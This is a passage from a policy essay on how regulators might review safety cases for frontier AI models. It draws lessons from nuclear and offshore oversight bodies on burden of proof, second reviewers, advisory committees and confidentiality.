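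If the threshold were law, an inspector would have to refuse a launch with an estimate of 1.01 casualties per 10,000, even if the company had made very cautious assumptions. An inspector who uses the threshold as guidance can consider how good the estimate is. But inspectors may then ignore the number when it is inconvenient, or treat it as a rule anyway, as British companies and regulators did with ONR's old target for radiation doses.

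Petti also looks at how far below its temperature and fuel-use limits a reactor stays, not just whether it stays below them, because a large margin is reassuring when the calculations are uncertain. An AI inspector could similarly ask how much more skill or time an attacker would need to defeat a model's safeguards. The inspector could at least test this margin, though it would not give a probability of catastrophe.

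### A stated burden of proof

Suppose two inspectors both think there is a 60% chance that a model's safeguards are adequate. Both will probably refuse if the developer has to convince them, and both will accept if the regulator has to show that the safeguards are inadequate. If the law doesn't say who has to prove what, one may accept and the other refuse, even though they agree about the evidence.

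British spaceflight law puts the burden of proof on the applicant, as nuclear and offshore law do. Dallas tells ONR's inspectors not to be "unduly reticent" about rejecting a submission that doesn't show the plant is safe, even if it might be. Buhl and colleagues want the same burden of proof for AI.

Putting the burden of proof on companies means that those with safe systems but weak evidence have to wait. It could also become an excuse, because an inspector can always say they are not yet convinced. Dallas therefore expects inspectors who reject a submission to tell the company exactly where the submission falls short. The law should also specify how convincing the evidence has to be, because one inspector might be satisfied at 80% confidence and another only at 99%.

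### Written reasons and a record of decisions

An inspector who has to explain a verdict may notice a gap in their own reasoning, and a manager or judge can check the explanation later. Dallas wants ONR's reports to state how far the company has met relevant good practice, not just that it has met "the intent" of the principles. If the company supports a claim only by word of mouth, the inspector should record who gave the assurance.

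ONR's inspectors also rate formal submissions green, amber or red, based on what the company first submitted and not on any improvements the inspectors later obtained. These ratings could help detect capture when a regulator accepts nearly everything. If it rated many of the original submissions amber, its inspectors were probably finding faults and getting companies to fix them. If it rated almost all of them green, either the companies were very good or the inspectors were too easily satisfied.

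Written reasons take time to prepare, and inspectors who fear a court case may write defensively. The reasons also do little for outsiders who can't read them. NOPSEMA gives companies its decisions in writing and offers a meeting after a refusal, but by default it keeps their submissions confidential.

A public record of past decisions helps inspectors treat similar cases alike. The NRC's *ACRS 2020 Letter Reports* indexes each letter from the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that year, with the date of any reply, so anyone can look up what the committee advised. Without such records, a body depends on what its longest-serving members remember. The committee's chairman, Greg Halnon, told the NRC that much of the committee's work relied on "tribal knowledge" when he joined. He found this confusing and started writing the knowledge down, which produced about 26 pages of guidance.

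Earlier decisions can also save time. *Improving the Efficiency of NRC Power Reactor Licensing* (Bowen, Ponangi and Meserve, 2026) compares two applications from Kairos Power to build the same type of reactor. The NRC took 18.4 months to finish its safety evaluation of the first and 10.2 months for the second. The advisory committee spent about 53 hours in preparatory meetings on the first and 19 on the second.

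AI developers also release successive versions of similar systems, but a small change in training can alter a model's behaviour unexpectedly, so an inspector could rely less on the earlier verdict. Petti praised a nuclear company for submitting its earlier application with every change marked. If an AI developer did the same with its safety case, the inspector could decide which tests the developer needed to repeat.

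### Separating the assessor from the decision-maker

At ONR, specialists assess the parts of a safety case in their field. The inspector responsible for the project or site uses their reports when deciding whether to grant permission. Outside contractors may advise the specialists but may not make regulatory decisions.

The inspector in charge deals with the company regularly and knows how much a delay would cost it. If someone else writes the technical assessment, the pressure to avoid a delay is less likely to influence the findings, and the record will show if anyone overrides them. Dallas accepts that deadlines can affect which case ONR looks at first, but not how deeply it looks. The main drawback is that the person who decides may understand the evidence less well than the person who assessed it.

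Separation also does little if the same managers are in charge of both people. An NRC engineer, Dr Ma, concluded that the building for a new reactor designed by NuScale was "likely unsafe" in a severe earthquake. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not Collapse in an Earthquake*, a panel and NRC managers reviewed and dismissed this dissent in April 2021. A senior NRC official replied that the commission's policy did not require complete certainty. The Union of Concerned Scientists campaigns on nuclear safety and took Ma's side, so its account doesn't settle who was right. But the NRC's dissent procedure did at least put the disagreement in writing, where outsiders could find it.

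Rules on which decisions get checked can create a bias. NOPSEMA's assessors must refer significant decisions to its Compliance Committee. The policy's examples of significant decisions are repeated refusals, and refusals that could delay a project enough to attract attention from the media or ministers. Assessors may therefore expect more scrutiny for refusing a doubtful case than for accepting it. It would be fairer to refer difficult acceptances as well.

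### A second reviewer

Suppose a reviewer wrongly accepts 20% of unsafe cases and wrongly rejects 10% of sound ones. A regulator adds a second, equally good reviewer and accepts a case only if both agree. If their mistakes are independent, they both accept an unsafe case

0.2 × 0.2 = 4%

of the time. But a sound case now has to get past two people, so the regulator wrongly rejects

1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%

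of sound cases.

Reviewers with similar training tend to make the same mistakes. We can describe this with a correlation r, which is 0 if their mistakes are independent and 1 if they always make the same ones. For an error rate of p, the chance that both make the mistake is

p² + r × p × (1 − p).

With p = 0.2 and r = 0.5, this gives 0.04 + 0.08 = 12%. The table also shows the result if the regulator follows the majority of three reviewers.

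| Rule for accepting a case | Unsafe cases accepted | Sound cases rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One reviewer accepts | 20% | 10% |
| Both of two accept, independent mistakes | 4% | 19% |
| Both of two accept, correlation of 0.5 | 12% | 14.5% |
| At least two of three accept, independent mistakes | 10.4% | 2.8% |

A second reviewer with a veto thus reduces unsafe acceptances but increases wrongful rejections. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 cases are unsafe, and that one reviewer accepts 2 unsafe cases and rejects 9 sound ones. With two independent reviewers, those numbers become 0.4 and 17.1, so there are about five more wrongful rejections for each unsafe acceptance prevented. That trade-off is worthwhile if an unsafe acceptance could kill thousands of people, but not for minor changes to a plant. If the reviewers' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second reviewer prevents half as many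 unsafe acceptances and adds half as many wrongful rejections. The ratio stays the same, but the regulator gets less benefit for the same salaries.

Majority voting among three independent reviewers reduces both kinds of error, but the regulator has to find and pay a third expert, and more unsafe cases get through than when two reviewers each have a veto. In practice, reviewers who disagree can do better than vote by discussing why they disagree and asking the company for more evidence. But each may also work less carefully because they expect the others to catch mistakes.

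The regulator gains most from reviewers who use different methods. For AI, one team might examine how the developer trained the model while another tries to misuse it.

### The US reactor safeguards committee

The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards is an example of a second review that uses a different method. It has up to 15 part-time members, who may each work no more than 130 days a year, and it reports directly to the NRC's commissioners. The NRC's staff check an application chapter by chapter against the rules. The committee starts from what the reactor must do to stay safe, such as controlling heat and containing radioactive material, and then looks closely at anything new in the design.

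Bowen and colleagues trace the committee's legal role to a dispute in 1956. A group of electricity companies wanted to build a sodium-cooled reactor in Michigan. The committee, whose reports were then private, told the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, that there was too little information to be sure the reactor would be safe at that site. The AEC issued a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one, and refused to show the report to Michigan's governor.

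Congress responded in 1957 by requiring the committee to review all applications for commercial reactors and publish its reports unless they were classified. The Atomic Energy Commission had objected that publicity would make the advice less candid. Congressional staff replied that experts were unlikely to change their findings just because the public could read them.

The committee still only advises. Halnon says it is "not a gate", so the calculation for two reviewers with vetoes doesn't apply to it directly. If the committee recommends a change, the NRC's staff publish a reply, and the commissioners settle any disagreement.

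The committee's advice has changed several designs. In 1959, it would not support a new type of reactor at Piqua without stronger containment, and the applicant agreed to add it. More recently, the committee raised a problem in its meetings about NuScale's reactor, which uses boron in the cooling water to absorb neutrons. After some accidents, water with too little boron could flow into the core and restart the chain reaction. In February 2020, according to an NRC reply to a staff dissent, NuScale recorded that it had not properly followed up recommendations from its own analysis. The company later added holes and slots inside the reactor to mix the boron better, according to a subsequent NRC document. The committee was not necessarily the only influence, because the staff member who dissented also said that NuScale had failed to analyse some of the ways this problem could occur.

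The committee reported that the NRC had adopted, or would adopt, about 85% of its recommendations from the 2023 fiscal year in full and the rest in part. This is weaker evidence than the NuScale case, because a committee could achieve a high adoption rate by recommending only easy changes. Bowen and colleagues think the committee has been valuable, but one of them, Richard Meserve, used to chair the NRC and may be inclined to think well of its procedures.

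The committee's reviews took about 3% to 11% of the total licensing time for new reactors. Dividing its budget by the number of reports gives a cost of roughly $183,000 to $245,000 per report. That excludes the time of the NRC's staff and the applicants, which may cost at least as much.

Many of the committee's reviews change nothing. Of six early permits for reactor sites since 2000, the committee recommended action on only one, where it wanted a clearer account of possible explosions on the Mississippi River. Rep. Harshbarger, who sponsored a bill to change the committee's role, argues in *Support the Nuclear Advisory Committee Reform Act* that the NRC has far more expertise than it did in 1957 and no longer needs a second review of nearly every application.

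The government is already narrowing the committee's work. An executive order of May 2025 cuts the committee's functions to the legal minimum and requires it to focus on what is "unique, novel and noteworthy", according to the NRC's *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards* page. In November 2026, the House of Representatives passed Harshbarger's bill, which would let the committee decline reviews, according to the House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Applauds House Passage of Six Bills*. The same month, the NRC announced a rule that would focus the committee's reviews on new and safety-significant matters. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the NRC receives significant objections, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026).

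Bowen and colleagues also want the committee to be able to skip routine reviews, as long as the committee itself decides when to do so. If the commissioners decided, they would probably rely on their staff, who might prefer that nobody check their work. Bowen and colleagues worry about political pressure too, since the Trump administration fired an NRC commissioner without cause. A committee for frontier AI that reviewed only new designs would still be busy, because most important models have new abilities.

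### Advice before the power to decide

Buhl and colleagues suggest that a new AI regulator advise before it gains the power to decide, because it would have little experience of judging safety cases. They expect reviewing AI safety cases to be more subjective than usual, and think practice would help reviewers improve. The law could start by requiring developers to submit safety cases to a regulator that could not penalise them or restrict a release. The regulator could add enforcement powers if future models turned out to pose a serious risk.

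A reviewer's early mistakes do less damage this way. The regulator could also use this period to give the same safety cases to two separate teams and see how often they disagreed. It would then know roughly how arbitrary its verdicts were before any became binding.

But a developer can ignore advice, and a dangerous model might arrive during the trial period. The trial period might also never end. Britain's AI Security Institute already tests models and advises developers, and ministers still haven't decided whether anyone should have the power to stop a release.

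The Michigan reactor shows how easily officials can set aside advice that the public never sees. An AI law could require the advisory body to publish its verdict, and require any developer that went ahead against that verdict to publish a reply. The law could also set a date when the body would gain binding powers unless legislators voted to delay them. The regulator would then have a deadline for learning how to review safety cases, and developers would know how long they had to prepare.

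### When the safety case is secret

Safety cases are harder to publish for AI than for most reactors. A full safety case might explain how to get past a model's safeguards, describe a dangerous test in useful detail or reveal how the developer trained the model. Buhl and colleagues warn that if safety cases are kept private, outsiders may be unable to tell whether a regulator is reviewing them properly. Long, technical safety cases would cause the same problem even if they were public.

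A regulator can partially remedy the arbitrariness by publishing guidance on how it reviews safety cases, explaining individual decisions, and letting auditors examine its work. Guidance shows how the regulator intends to review cases, but not whether it does so. An explanation shows how the regulator justified one decision, but readers have to trust its description of the evidence. Auditors provide the strongest check because they can compare the explanation with the secret evidence, but only if they understand AI and are independent of the regulator and the developer. Buhl and colleagues recommend that developers also consider sharing redacted safety cases with outside researchers and the public.

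The reactor committee handles secrets by closing all or part of some meetings. Over four recent years, about 55% of its meetings were fully open, 38% had an open part followed by a closed one, and 7% were fully closed. Its letters are supposed to make sense to someone who hasn't read the application. An AI committee could likewise discuss the general argument in public and the details of an attack in private.

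This works only if companies don't label too much as secret. Petti said one of the committee's most difficult letters concerned an application in which everything was proprietary. Members could look at the information on a screen but couldn't discuss it in the open meeting. He thinks such cases are isolated, and the committee now asks applicants to present their safety cases as openly as they can.

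AI developers have a similar temptation. A developer that controlled the redactions could remove the weakest parts of its argument along with the dangerous ones. It would be safer for the developer to propose redactions and the regulator to decide on them.
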